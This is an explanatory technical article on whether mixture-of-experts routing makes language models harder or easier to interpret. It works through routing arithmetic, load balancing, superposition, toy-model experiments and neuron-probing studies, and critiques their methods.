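# Mixture-of-experts models and interpretability: does routing make neural networks harder to understand?

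## How a routed network works and what it means to understand one

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model is a neural network in which some layers hold many separate sub-networks, called experts, and run only a few of them on each token (a word or part of a word). A small learned function, the router, scores the experts for each token, and the scores determine which ones run. A dense model uses all its parameters on every token. Interpretability is the study of what the parts of a trained network respond to and how they produce an output together. Researchers developed most of its methods on dense models, and they disagree about whether routing makes networks harder or easier to understand.

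### From a feed-forward layer to a layer of experts

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one running vector for each token, the residual stream, and every layer reads that vector and adds something to it. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network then works on each token by itself. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, write the update from layer $l$ to the next as

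$$r^{(l+1)} = r^{(l)} + \Delta r_{\text{attn}} + \Delta r_{\text{ffn}}.$$

The final vector is therefore the sum of everything the layers added, and much interpretability work depends on this. A few recent models work differently. Kimi (2026), the developer of the large open model Kimi K3, replaced the sum with a mechanism that selectively retrieves earlier layers' vectors.

The feed-forward network in most current models computes

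$$h = \text{Swish}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x), \qquad \text{FFN}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\,h.$$

Two matrices turn the token's vector $x$ into two vectors, usually longer than $x$. The Swish function keeps negative entries of the first vector near zero and leaves large positive entries almost unchanged. The network then multiplies the two vectors entry by entry (the symbol $\odot$) to get $h$, and a third matrix, $W_{\text{down}}$, brings $h$ back to the size of the residual stream. Each entry of $h$ is a neuron. Neuron $j$ has a fixed direction, column $j$ of $W_{\text{down}}$, and its value sets how much of that direction the layer adds.

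An MoE layer puts $N$ such networks side by side, each with its own three matrices, and a router in front of them. For one token the computation goes like this:

1. The router multiplies $x$ by a matrix $W_r$, which gives one score $s_i$ for each expert.
2. The layer keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores, the set $\mathcal{K}$, and skips all the others.
3. A softmax turns the scores of the kept experts into positive weights that sum to 1: $g_i = e^{s_i} / \sum_{j \in \mathcal{K}} e^{s_j}$.
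4. Each kept expert computes its own output $E_i(x)$.
5. The layer adds the weighted sum $y = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{K}} g_i E_i(x)$ to the residual stream.

Many models, though not all, also have shared experts, which run on every token without routing and whose outputs are added to those of the routed experts. According to Li (2026), in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, a shared expert is meant to hold what is needed for every token, so that the routed experts don't each have to learn it.

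Suppose a layer has four experts, A to D, with $k = 2$, and the router gives a token the scores 2, 1, 0 and −1. Only A and B run. Since $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^1 \approx 2.72$, the weights are $7.39/10.11 \approx 0.73$ for A and 0.27 for B. If the residual stream had only two dimensions, and A produced (4, 0) while B produced (0, 2), the layer would add about (2.92, 0.54).

Conventions differ at the third step. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) describes a layer that applies the softmax to all the scores before selecting experts. The same four scores then give A and B weights of 0.64 and 0.24. Their ratio is unchanged, but the weights no longer sum to 1, so the size of the layer's output depends a little on the scores of experts that did not run.

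An expert with a high weight can still have a small effect. If A had produced (0.1, 0) in the example, it would have added 0.07 to the stream and B 0.54, although A's weight was almost three times B's. Herbst and colleagues note that in real models, too, a selected expert may output a vector near zero. Selection is also abrupt. If C's score rose from 0.99 to 1.01, C would replace B entirely, and a different set of matrices would process the token. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, called such jumps "theoretically scary" but had not seen them cause trouble in practice. Their concern was training a good model, so their experience doesn't settle whether the jumps make a model harder to explain.

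### How much of the network one token uses

Routing sparsity is the number of active experts divided by the total in the layer, $k/N$. It is 0.5 in the toy example, and a smaller ratio means sparser routing. Total parameters are all the numbers the model has learned; active parameters are those that take part in processing one token. Roughly,

$$P_{\text{active}} \approx P_{\text{always on}} + \frac{k}{N}\,P_{\text{routed}}.$$

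*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, Institute of Foundation Models, 2026) gives the full configuration of a current open model with 61 layers. The first three layers keep an ordinary feed-forward network. Each of the other 58 has one shared expert and 192 routed experts, 8 of which run per token, so routing sparsity is 8/192, or about 0.042. Excluding the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back, the model has 376 billion parameters, of which 23.6 billion are active per token.

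These figures follow from the sizes of the matrices. Each expert consists of three matrices of 6,144 by 1,792, or about 33 million parameters, so the model's 11,136 routed experts have 368 billion in total. Each token uses one twenty-fourth of these, or 15.3 billion. Every token also uses the model's remaining 8.3 billion parameters, which are mostly attention, plus the shared experts and the first three layers.

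The eight routed experts and one shared expert that process a token have 16,128 neurons in total, nearly the same as the 16,384 in one of this model's ordinary feed-forward layers. So for any single token, an MoE layer is about as wide as a dense one. But those neurons come from a pool of roughly 346,000, and the next token may use almost entirely different ones.

Published counts of active parameters are not always comparable, because developers differ in what they include. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), for example, reports 3.31 billion active parameters for its model without the input embedding and 3.75 billion with it.

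The reason for building models this way is cost. The K2 Team also trained a smaller MoE model with 4.7 billion active parameters and a dense model with 32.2 billion on the same data. At the end of pre-training the MoE model trailed by only 1.2 to 3.7 points on four standard benchmarks, *K2-Horizon* reports. (That smaller model also routes inside attention, where it selects 4 of 64 "value experts" per token, so routing is no longer confined to feed-forward layers.)

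### Why training has to spread the tokens

Without intervention, a router tends to send nearly every token to a few experts. An expert outside the top $k$ contributes nothing to the output for a token, so it receives no training signal from that token. Shazeer and colleagues observed that the imbalance reinforces itself, because favored experts train faster and improve, which leads the router to favor them more. Gradient descent can't correct this through the selection itself, since a tiny change in a score usually leaves the top $k$ unchanged. Scardapane, Baiocchi and colleagues (2024) note in *Conditional computation in neural networks* that the gradient of such a hard selection is zero almost everywhere. The router therefore has to learn through the weights $g_i$, which exist only for the experts that ran.

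*Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) distinguishes two problems. One is routing collapse, where most experts stay undertrained. The other is wasted hardware. Developers place experts on different processors, so if one expert gets most of the tokens, the other processors sit idle until it finishes.

Load balancing is the training pressure that counters this. The usual form adds a second term to the training objective. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) gives it as

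$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, n \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i P_i,$$

where $n$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ the fraction of tokens that went to expert $i$, $P_i$ the average probability the router gave it, and $\lambda$ the strength of the pressure. With four experts and perfectly even traffic, every $f_i$ and $P_i$ is 1/4, and the sum times four is 1. If all traffic goes to one expert, the result is 4. Training lowers the term by moving probability away from crowded experts. Too large a $\lambda$ hurts the model at its main task, because evenness and specialization can pull in opposite directions.

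*Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) proposes an alternative that adds no term to the objective. Each expert gets a bias, a number added to its score before the selection. The training procedure lowers the bias of experts that have recently been busy and raises the bias of idle ones. In the toy example, suppose B is overloaded and has a bias of −0.6, while C is idle and has a bias of +0.6. Their adjusted scores are 0.4 and 0.6, so the token goes to A and C, even though B scored higher than C on the token's content alone. In experiments with models of up to 3 billion parameters, this method gave better balance and better performance than the auxiliary term. However, *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) reports that the bias alone is not enough and works best alongside a weakened auxiliary term.

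Some training systems also cap the number of tokens each expert processes, often at twice what it would get if tokens were divided evenly. Tokens over the cap go to the next-best expert or skip that layer's experts.

Load balancing matters for interpreting routing because a router's behavior reflects the pressure to keep every expert in use as well as what the tokens are like. The balancing method also affects the router's internals. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) compares two versions of a model with 64 routed experts, six active, in nine MoE layers. The vectors that the router uses to score the experts became much more alike with the auxiliary term than with bias balancing, where their average similarities were between 0.13 and 0.32. Two models with the same equations may therefore differ in how much their routers' weights reveal.

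### Where the idea came from

Conditional computation means running only some parts of a network, chosen according to the input. MoE layers are its best-known form, though a network can also skip some input tokens or whole layers. Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton introduced the mixture of experts in 1991. In their version a gating network weighted the experts' outputs, but Li points out that all the experts usually ran, so adding experts added computation. Shazeer and colleagues made the selection sparse at scale in 2017. They placed an expert layer between two layers of a recurrent language model, kept four experts active per word, and raised the total from 4 to 4,096 with about the same amount of computation. The largest version had 24 percent lower perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next word. Later work moved the design into transformers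 and then toward more and smaller experts.

Most leading open models now use mixture-of-experts routing. In late 2026, the top dozen models in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* each activated about 3 to 7 percent of their parameters per token. Kimi K3 selects 16 of 896 experts, a routing sparsity of 0.018. Interpretability methods that work only on dense models therefore can't be applied to most of the strongest models that outsiders can inspect.

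### The vocabulary of interpretability

Neurons are the most obvious thing to look at because they are already in the network and anyone can record their activations. In an MoE layer, each neuron belongs to one expert. Neuron 5 of expert A is unrelated to neuron 5 of expert B, and when an expert does not run on a token, its neurons have no activation value for that token.

Researchers hope to find features, which are properties of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in French" or "a bracket is still open here". They usually treat a feature as a direction in activation space, so the activation vector extends further along that direction when the property is present.

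Neurons often do not correspond one-to-one with features. A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one concept and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. For example, a neuron active on both Korean text and chemical formulas would be polysemantic.

The standard explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. For example, three features can share a plane with their directions 120 degrees apart. When only the first is present, at strength 1, a reading along its direction gives 1 and readings along the other two give −0.5. Setting negative readings to zero then recovers all three strengths exactly. When two features are present at strength 1, each reads 0.5 because each lowers the other's reading by 0.5. Overlap causes little error as long as the features rarely occur together, and most features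 of text are rare.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for undoing the overlap. It is a second, much simpler network, which researchers train on the activations of a finished model. In the version that Lasy and colleagues use, it computes

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}},$$

and training minimizes the squared difference between the original activation $x$ and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The vector $z$ has more entries than $x$, but all except a few are zero. An activation with thousands of nonzero entries might come out as "French, 3.1; legal text, 1.8; start of a quotation, 0.9". The labels are not part of the output. A person or another language model supplies them afterwards by looking at the texts on which each entry is active.

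A transcoder has the same kind of sparse dictionary as an SAE, but it takes a layer's input and predicts the layer's output. An SAE can show that "legal text" is present after a layer, while a transcoder can show that the word *plaintiff* going in leads to "legal text" coming out, which is closer to explaining what the layer does.

Attribution estimates how much an internal component contributed to an output. Direct logit attribution, one common method, uses the fact that the residual stream is a sum. A logit is the model's score for a possible next token, before the scores become probabilities. Take the vector $v$ that a component added, apply a linear approximation of the model's final normalization, and multiply by the column of the output matrix $W_U$ that belongs to token $t$:

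$$A_{v \to t} = \text{LN}_{\text{linear}}(v)^{\top}\, W_U[:, t].$$

Direct logit attribution measures how much a component's output directly adds to the logit for a given token. For an expert, that output is $g_i E_i(x)$, the expert's output multiplied by its routing weight. If the model continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris", the method might attribute 1.2 points of the "Paris" logit to one expert in layer 20. It leaves out any effect the expert has through later layers.

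### Three things that "understanding" can mean

Claims that a network is or is not interpretable often talk past each other because they have different aims in view.

The most modest aim is to describe what a part of the network responds to, for example that a neuron is active on dates or that an expert runs on closing brackets. Lasy and colleagues test such descriptions by giving a language model an explanation of an expert and measuring how accurately the model predicts which tokens the expert will run on. But a correct description of when an expert runs doesn't show whether the expert does anything important on those tokens.

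A stronger aim is to predict what happens when someone changes the part, for example by removing it. Developers need such predictions to suppress a behavior or repair a fault. Routing makes the effect of removing a part less definite than it is in a dense model, because the other experts' weights may change too. With expert A in place, the toy layer adds (2.92, 0.54). If A's output becomes zero and nothing else changes, the layer adds (0, 0.54). If B takes the whole weight, the layer adds (0, 2). If C replaces A among the selected experts, B gets a weight of 0.73 and C gets 0.27, so the layer adds (0, 1.46) plus C's weighted output. An experiment that removes an expert therefore has to specify which of these changes it makes.

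The most demanding aim is to explain a whole computation, from the input tokens through the layers to the output, so that each step follows from the ones before. In a dense model, that means tracing how features in one layer give rise to features in the next. In an MoE model, it also means explaining the router's choices, since they determine which matrices process the token. In one layer of the K2 Team's largest model, the router can select any of about 40 trillion sets of eight experts. Nobody can study those sets one at a time, so a full explanation needs a general account of what the router responds to and what the experts do.

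## Why routing was expected to hinder understanding, and why to help it

One can argue for either expectation from the architecture alone. A routed network has more parameters, more possible combinations of parts, and less data for each part, which should make it harder to understand. But routing may also sort the network's contents so that each part has fewer jobs to do, which should make it easier to understand.

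### More parameters to examine

Scardapane and colleagues are mostly hopeful that conditional computation will improve explainability, but they note that analyzing every expert by hand can take a lot of time in a network with thousands of them. They suggest that language models might do some of this work.

That complaint applies to any large network. Routing adds a gap between how much a model computes and how much there is to explain. The K2 Team's largest model has about 16 times as many parameters as it uses on one token, so explaining its behavior on every kind of text means accounting for far more parameters than explaining its behavior on a single token.

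How serious this problem is depends on which dense model the MoE model is compared with. An MoE model has far more parameters than a dense model that does the same amount of computation per token. Compared with a dense model that has the same total number of parameters, it uses far fewer of them for each token. The fairest comparison is probably between models of equal ability, where the MoE model tends to have more parameters in total but fewer active for each token.

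Size also matters because the standard tools take a lot of computation. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a sparse dictionary usually has more parameters than the layer it describes. The K2 Team's model would need 11,136 dictionaries, one for each routed expert. The dictionaries also lose information. The same review reports that when researchers replaced activations inside GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million entries, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation.

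### Trillions of possible combinations

A layer that runs 8 of 128 experts can choose among

$$\binom{128}{8} = \frac{128!}{8!\;120!} \approx 1.43 \times 10^{12}$$

sets, or about 1.4 trillion. Two such layers in a row allow about $2 \times 10^{24}$ pairs of sets.

The number of possible expert sets overstates the difficulty. Within a layer, an expert's output $E_i(x)$ does not depend on which other experts run. The layer multiplies each selected expert's output by a weight $g_i$ and adds up the results, and the other selected experts affect only that weight. Anyone who understood the 128 experts and the router would therefore understand the layer's output for all 1.4 trillion sets. Dense layers also have far more combinations than this. If each neuron counts as either on or off, a dense layer with 16,384 neurons has $2^{16384}$ possible patterns, and researchers have still learned a fair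 amount about dense models.

The worry is more serious across layers. The next layer's router and experts receive the sum of the experts' outputs and respond to it nonlinearly, so the effect of a set of experts on later layers may not be predictable from the effects of each expert alone.

Even there, the router may use only a small fraction of the possible sets. A sample of a million tokens can contain at most a million sets per layer, less than a millionth of the number possible. The actual number depends on how regular the router is. If the 128 experts always ran in the same 16 groups of eight, a researcher could easily list every set. If every set were equally likely, a million tokens would probably contain no repeats, and almost every new sentence would use sets that nobody had tested. Each expert gets one-sixteenth of the tokens in both cases, so researchers can't tell from load balancing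 which is closer to the truth and have to measure which sets the router uses.

### Less data for each expert

If 8 of 128 experts are active for each token and the load is perfectly balanced, each expert processes 6.25 percent of the tokens, or 62,500 from a million-token sample. To give every expert as many examples as a dense layer gets from that sample, researchers need 16 times as much text. For Kimi K3, which runs 16 of 896 experts, they need 56 times as much. Text is plentiful, so the main burden is the extra computation. The least-used experts require even more because real traffic is never perfectly even.

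Routing could either help or hurt with rare concepts. Suppose a concept appears on 100 of the million tokens. If the router routes tokens without regard to it, each expert receives about six examples, too few to learn much from. If the router sends all 100 to one expert, they make up one in 625 of that expert's tokens instead of one in 10,000. So the shortage of data is serious only to the extent that experts fail to specialize.

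Selective data also creates a subtler problem. Sharkey and colleagues report that SAEs trained on ordinary pre-training text generally lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text had them. Researchers could misread individual experts for the same reason. If an expert mostly handles refusals in conversation, a researcher who had sampled only web pages might think it specializes in something else, or in nothing in particular.

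### Tools built for other models

Sharkey and colleagues write that the great majority of mechanistic interpretability research up to early 2025 studied convolutional image networks and text models of the BERT and GPT types. They consider it an open question how far the findings generalize. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) likewise states that comparatively little work has examined how MoE models represent information, and that it is unclear whether intuitions from dense models carry over.

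This is a reason for caution more than for expecting failure. Some methods have already transferred between architectures that differ more, for instance from transformers to certain state space models, which process text without attention. An MoE transformer keeps both attention and the residual stream, so researchers can train an SAE on the stream, or apply direct logit attribution to an expert's output, just as they would in a dense model. The methods most at risk are those that estimate a cause from small changes, because the selection of experts changes abruptly.

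### Less reason for neurons to share

The most developed argument that routing should help understanding concerns why dense models use superposition. A dense layer does the same computation for every neuron on every token, whether or not the neuron contributes anything. If a neuron were reserved for a concept that appears once in 10,000 tokens, its computation would be wasted on the other 9,999, so the model does better if several rare concepts share the neuron.

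In an MoE layer, a neuron uses computation only when its expert runs. For each token, the K2 Team's model runs less than a twentieth of the neurons in each MoE layer. Superposition and routing both take advantage of the fact that most concepts are absent from most tokens, so a model that already does this through routing should gain less from superposition.

Routing may also prevent the neuron sharing that causes the least interference. In a dense layer, Korean text and chemical formulas can share a neuron with little interference because they seldom occur together. If the router sends them to different experts, they can't share one. The concepts that remain together in an expert are then more likely to be related ones, which do occur together and would interfere if they shared a neuron.

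There are several ways for this to go wrong:

- The model may use the extra neurons to store more concepts instead of storing the same ones more cleanly. Text contains an enormous supply of rare names and facts, so there is always something more to store.
- Concepts that matter on all kinds of tokens may need a copy in many experts, which uses up part of the larger pool. (Shared experts are meant to limit this.)
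- Every expert writes into the same residual stream, which in the K2 Team's model has 6,144 dimensions. Routing adds neurons but no room in the stream, so superposition there could even get worse.

Sharkey and colleagues are cautious for a related reason. They write that many attempts to train models with interpretable activations have produced models that perform worse than ordinary ones and still let superposition "sneak through". Early measurements nevertheless support optimism about neurons. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) reports less superposition than in comparable dense models, and Herbst and colleagues find that expert neurons are less polysemantic.

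### A head start from the router

A dense layer has thousands of neurons, with no indication of which belong together. An MoE layer is already divided into experts, and for each token the router outputs a short list of the experts it selected. If an expert runs mostly on computer code, a useful first guess is that its neurons are involved in processing code. Scardapane and colleagues say that plots of routing decisions almost always give valuable insight into a model's predictions, but that the field lacks principled benchmarks for analyzing them. This matters because, among thousands of experts, a few will look specialized by chance.

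This argument is weakest in assuming that people can make sense of how the model divides work among its experts. Training rewards a model for predicting text and for spreading work across its experts, and neither requires categories that a human would recognize. Scardapane and colleagues cite evidence that many routing decisions don't depend on context and may become fixed early in training. They also mention a method that assigned experts at random and got surprisingly good results. If a model can work well with random assignment, good performance is not evidence that its experts have distinct jobs.

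Experience with other architectural components is also discouraging. Sharkey and colleagues argue that networks do not naturally decompose into these components. Single neurons respond to unrelated things, and so do attention heads, the parallel units that designers split attention into. Whole layers seem too coarse. Experts are architectural components too, so we would need a reason to expect them to be easier to interpret than heads.

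An expert has one advantage over an attention head because it runs only on tokens that the router selects for it, while all the heads in a standard attention layer run on every token. The review suggests that experts may become individually interpretable if there are enough of them and their activation is sparse enough. By that prediction, models with many small experts should be easier to interpret than models with a few large ones.

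Dense models may be more modular than they look. Scardapane and colleagues describe studies that convert a trained dense model into an MoE model by clustering its activations, and some of these studies suggest that modules emerge without routing. Researchers might therefore be able to find part of what routing offers in dense models.

### Whether smaller pieces are easier

Another hope is that five small networks are easier to understand than one large one. Suppose the work is proportional to the number of pairs of units that might interact. A network of 1,000 units has 499,500 pairs. Five separate networks of 200 units have 19,900 pairs each, or 99,500 in total, which reduces the work by about 80 percent.

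But the saving comes entirely from ignoring the 400,000 pairs that cross from one group to another, and in an MoE model many of them can't be ignored. Neurons in the same feed-forward layer all read the same vector and add to the same stream, so they don't feed one another even in a dense model. The interactions that make networks hard to follow run from one layer to the next, and routing still allows them. Any expert in layer 5 can write something that any expert in layer 6 reads. Attention also carries information between tokens, so an expert that ran on an earlier word can influence one that runs on a later word. Routing helps here only if some experts rarely or never affect each other in practice.

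If the modules really are close to separate, the effort of understanding a network grows in proportion to its size, since each new module takes about as much work as the last. If the modules interact more than that, or if people fail to recognize them, effort grows faster than size and large models become increasingly impractical to understand. Even proportional growth may require too much effort. If understanding a module takes 100 times the resources needed to train it, understanding a perfectly modular network takes 100 times the resources needed to train the whole network. Lessons from the first modules might lower that ratio for later ones, but it would have to fall a lot.

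*Neural net / decision tree hybrids*, a forum proposal from the period of GPT-3, estimates that people had managed to understand about 50,000 parameters well enough to rebuild them, and expresses hope for 500,000 within a few years. A hypothetical model with 300 trillion parameters would contain 600 million pieces of 500,000 parameters, which the proposal considers far too many to study one by one. It describes mixture-of-experts models as a step in the right direction that doesn't go far enough. Experts are still too large by this standard. For example, one expert in the K2 Team's model has about 33 million parameters, 66 times the hoped-for size.

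The proposal recommends dividing networks further than performance alone would justify and accepting a small loss in ability. It also recommends limiting what the modules can pass to one another, so that people can check their communication as well as the modules themselves. Standard MoE models have no such limits. Finer division is not always better because, as the proposal warns, it creates more pieces to keep track of.

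### Four separate questions

The arguments on the two sides concern at least four different questions:

1. Are the neurons clearer? The superposition argument predicts that a neuron inside an expert responds to fewer concepts than a neuron in a comparable dense model.
2. Are the experts describable? The router gives a head start only if someone can say briefly what an expert runs on and what it contributes, and if the description holds up on new text.
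3. Do paths carry meaning? An expert path is the sequence of experts that a token visits across layers. The huge number of possible paths matters much less if similar tokens follow similar ones.
4. Can researchers predict effects? Someone who removes or changes an expert needs to know what the model will then do.

The answers can differ within one model. One expert might contain 1,792 neurons that each respond to a single concept, but the concepts might be so unrelated that no short description covers the whole expert. Another might run only on legal text, which makes it easy to describe, while each of its neurons mixes several legal ideas. Paths could sort tokens by topic even if no single expert did, just as two digits together can identify something that neither identifies alone. A researcher who had described all of these correctly might still mispredict the effect of removing an expert,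 because the routers in later layers may then send tokens to different experts.

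## Whether neurons inside experts respond to fewer concepts

Some researchers have tested this by training tiny networks whose features they choose in advance, and others by searching the neurons of real language models for particular concepts. In both kinds of test, neurons in MoE models appear to respond to fewer concepts than neurons in dense models. But neither kind separates the effect of routing from that of having more neurons, and recent work suggests that neurons in dense models respond to fewer concepts than most researchers had assumed.

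### A network small enough to check

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so nobody can count how many share a dimension. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* avoids this problem by using toy networks that compress a list of numbers and then restore it. Each number represents one feature and is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The features outnumber the hidden dimensions, so the network has to drop some features or let them overlap.

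Each expert $e$ has a matrix $W^e$ that turns an input $x$ with $n$ features into $m$ hidden values. The same matrix, transposed, turns them back:

$$\hat{x}^e = \text{ReLU}\big((W^e)^{\top} W^e x + b^e\big).$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. A router picks $k$ experts and adds up their reconstructions with weights that sum to 1. Training penalizes the squared error on each feature, weighted by its importance. Column $i$ of expert $e$'s matrix, $W_i^e$, is the direction the expert uses for feature $i$. Its length is near 1 if the expert stores the feature and near 0 if it doesn't.

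The paper measures what fraction of a dimension a feature has to itself:

$$D_i^e = \frac{\|W_i^e\|^2}{\sum_j \big(\hat{W}_i^e \cdot W_j^e\big)^2},$$

where $\hat{W}_i^e$ is $W_i^e$ rescaled to length 1. Take an expert with one hidden dimension. If it stores only feature 1, with $W_1 = 1$, the score is 1/1 = 1. If it stores two features in opposite directions, $W_1 = 1$ and $W_2 = -1$, the numerator is still 1 but the denominator is $1^2 + (-1)^2 = 2$, so each feature scores 0.5.

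The opposed pair works well as long as the features rarely occur together. With zero biases, the hidden value is $x_1 - x_2$. The model reconstructs the input (0.9, 0) exactly, but (0.9, 0.4) gives a hidden value of 0.5, which the model reconstructs as (0.5, 0).

The paper finds that the scores of all features in a trained network add up to roughly its number of hidden dimensions, whether the network is dense or routed. The two kinds of network can still differ in how many features share those dimensions.

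In this paper, "monosemantic" means that a feature does not overlap with other features. Two features can have perpendicular directions and still be spread over the same two neurons, so that both neurons respond to both features. The toy model therefore tests the superposition argument but provides only indirect evidence about neurons.

### Less overlap, but a worse reconstruction

The main comparison uses 100 equally important features and 20 hidden dimensions in total. The dense network keeps all 20 dimensions together. The routed networks divide them among 4 experts with 5 dimensions each ($k = 1$), 10 experts with 2 dimensions each ($k = 2$), or 20 experts with 1 dimension each ($k = 5$). The dense network stored the most features per dimension, and networks with more experts stored fewer. The routed networks stored about one feature per dimension.

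The dense network also reconstructed its inputs better at every level of feature sparsity. Its loss was about 0.03 to 0.08 lower, and the gap shrank as the number of experts grew. In a smaller illustration with 20 features and six dimensions, the dense network stored 10 features and a network of three experts stored 8. The experts therefore seem to represent features more cleanly partly because they leave some out, so the abstract's suggestion that interpretability need not reduce performance looks too strong. However, the networks were matched on total size, not on computation per input. The one with 4 experts used only 5 of its 20 dimensions on any input, and a dense network with the same computation per input would have had only 5 dimensions.

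The decline also has a geometric reason that has little to do with routing. A one-dimensional expert has only two directions, so it can't usefully hold many more than two features, whatever the router does. A 20-dimensional space has room for many nearly perpendicular directions. Cutting a network into very small pieces therefore limits overlap by itself, but real experts have hundreds or thousands of neurons. The paper attributes the effect to routing sparsity, but $k/N$ stays between 0.2 and 0.25 in all three routed networks, while the number and size of the experts vary.

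The measure itself has a problem. The paper defines features per dimension as

$$\frac{1}{k} \sum_{e} p_e\, \frac{\|W^e\|_F^2}{m}.$$

The term $\|W^e\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared lengths of the expert's feature directions, which is roughly the number of features it stores. The paper describes $p_e$ both as the probability that expert $e$ runs and as the expert's average weight after selection. These are different quantities, since the probabilities sum to $k$, the number of experts that run on each input, while the weights sum to 1.

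Suppose each of the 20 one-dimensional experts stores an opposed pair, so there are two features per dimension. With balanced routing and $k = 5$, each expert runs with probability 0.25, and the formula correctly gives $\frac{1}{5} \times 20 \times 0.25 \times 2 = 2$. Using each expert's average weight, 0.05, in place of that probability gives 0.4, which would make the network appear to have no overlap even though every expert's features overlap.

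If the paper used the weights, dividing by $k$ automatically halves the measure for the network with 10 experts and cuts it to a fifth for the one with 20. The division has no effect when $k = 1$, so the measure drops from the dense network to the one with 4 experts under either definition. The further drop with 10 and 20 experts may come partly or entirely from the formula.

### Blurred boundaries

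Earlier work on dense toy networks found phase changes. As a feature becomes rarer or more important, the network switches abruptly between ignoring it, storing it in superposition and giving it a dimension of its own. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* repeats the experiment on mixture-of-experts networks with two or three features, one or two dimensions per expert, and one active expert. For each combination of rarity and importance, it trains ten networks and keeps the one with the lowest loss.

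The dense networks again showed the sharp boundaries. In the routed networks, the boundaries mostly disappeared, and the experts tended to store the feature with less overlap. But each expert was as large as the whole dense network, so a network with two or three experts had two or three times the capacity, and we would expect less overlap. The routed networks also trained less reliably and varied more between neighboring settings, which would blur any boundary that existed.

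A larger experiment trained 100 networks, each with 100 features and ten experts of ten dimensions, which is enough dimensions for each feature to have its own. With ordinary random initialization, 461 of the 1,000 experts stored no feature cleanly, 387 stored one, 138 stored two, and 14 stored more. The networks averaged about seven clean features each. The clean features did match the routing. An expert with one of them handled about 10 percent of all inputs, but 18 percent of the inputs that contained its feature and 67 percent of those that contained only that feature.

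One likely reason there are so few is that each input goes to a single expert, which must restore every feature in it, so the experts can't divide the features among themselves. The paper describes a routed network with no overlap, but it needs a separate expert for every combination of features that can occur together. For 100 features and ten dimensions per expert, that is $\binom{100}{10}$, or about 17 trillion experts.

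### Searching real models for single-concept neurons

Herbst and colleagues worked with real language models and a method called k-sparse probing. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to detect a concept from a model's internal activations, and a sparse probe may read only a few neurons. Call the number of neurons $q$, since $k$ already stands for the number of active experts. For one concept, such as "this token is in a LaTeX subscript", the procedure is as follows:

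1. Collect 5,000 tokens, half of them with the concept and half without.
2. Record the neuron activations in one dense layer or one expert. For an expert, keep only the tokens that the router sent to it.
3. For each neuron, compare its average activation on tokens with and without the concept, and select the $q$ neurons with the largest difference.
4. Train a logistic regression on three quarters of the tokens to predict the concept from those $q$ activations.
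5. Test it on the remaining quarter.

The test score is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged tokens that have the concept) with recall (the share of the concept's tokens that the probe flags). The researchers repeated the probing for every layer, and for every expert in MoE models, and reported the best result. If a concept is spread over many neurons, a probe with $q = 1$ should do badly and improve as $q$ grows. If one neuron tracks the concept, $q = 1$ should already do about as well as $q = 64$.

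The study tested six dense and six MoE models on 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 LaTeX concepts, 20 programming concepts and 10 properties of text, such as consisting only of digits. Most of these concepts concern the form of the text, and none resembles a legal topic or the refusal of a harmful request.

MoE models often came close to their best score with a single neuron. Dense models did much worse at $q = 1$ and partly caught up as $q$ increased. The pattern held in all four categories, and the MoE results varied less from concept to concept.

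Herbst and colleagues base most of their argument about causes on two comparisons. The first is between OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters per token, and OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family that uses all 7 billion. OLMo-7B's single neurons scored clearly lower, and the researchers conclude that sparse routing explains the difference better than size does. The second is between MoE models. Mixtral-8x7B, with a routing sparsity of 0.25, beat its dense counterparts but scored noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has a sparsity of about 0.06. If that trend continues, the industry's move toward sparser routing will also make neurons easier to interpret. The researchers don't claim that experts are entirely monosemantic, and they expect some superposition to remain.

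### More candidates and easier tests

The procedure gives MoE models several advantages that have nothing to do with how clean their neurons are.

The most obvious difference is the number of candidates, since reporting the best result favors a model with more places to probe. For a given $q$, each concept gets 32 probes in OLMo-7B, one per layer, and 1,024 in OLMoE, one for each of the 64 experts in its 16 layers. The two models have roughly the same total number of parameters, but OLMoE has three times as many neurons.

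Filtering the tokens makes the problem worse. If the load is even, an OLMoE expert receives an eighth of the 5,000 tokens, and only about 156 of those are in its test set. Scores from small test sets vary more, so the best of many scores is likely to be high partly by chance. The paper describes a training set and a test set, but no third set for choosing the top scorer.

We can estimate the size of this effect by assuming that every probe in every model correctly classifies 80 percent of tokens in the long run. The last column below gives the best score we would then expect to find by luck, if routing is even and errors are independent.

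| Model | Routing sparsity | Neurons | Probes per concept | Test tokens per probe | Best score expected by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | dense | 352,000 | 32 | 1,250 | 0.82 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.25 | 3.67 million | 256 | 312 | 0.86 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.125 | 1.05 million | 1,024 | 156 | 0.90 |
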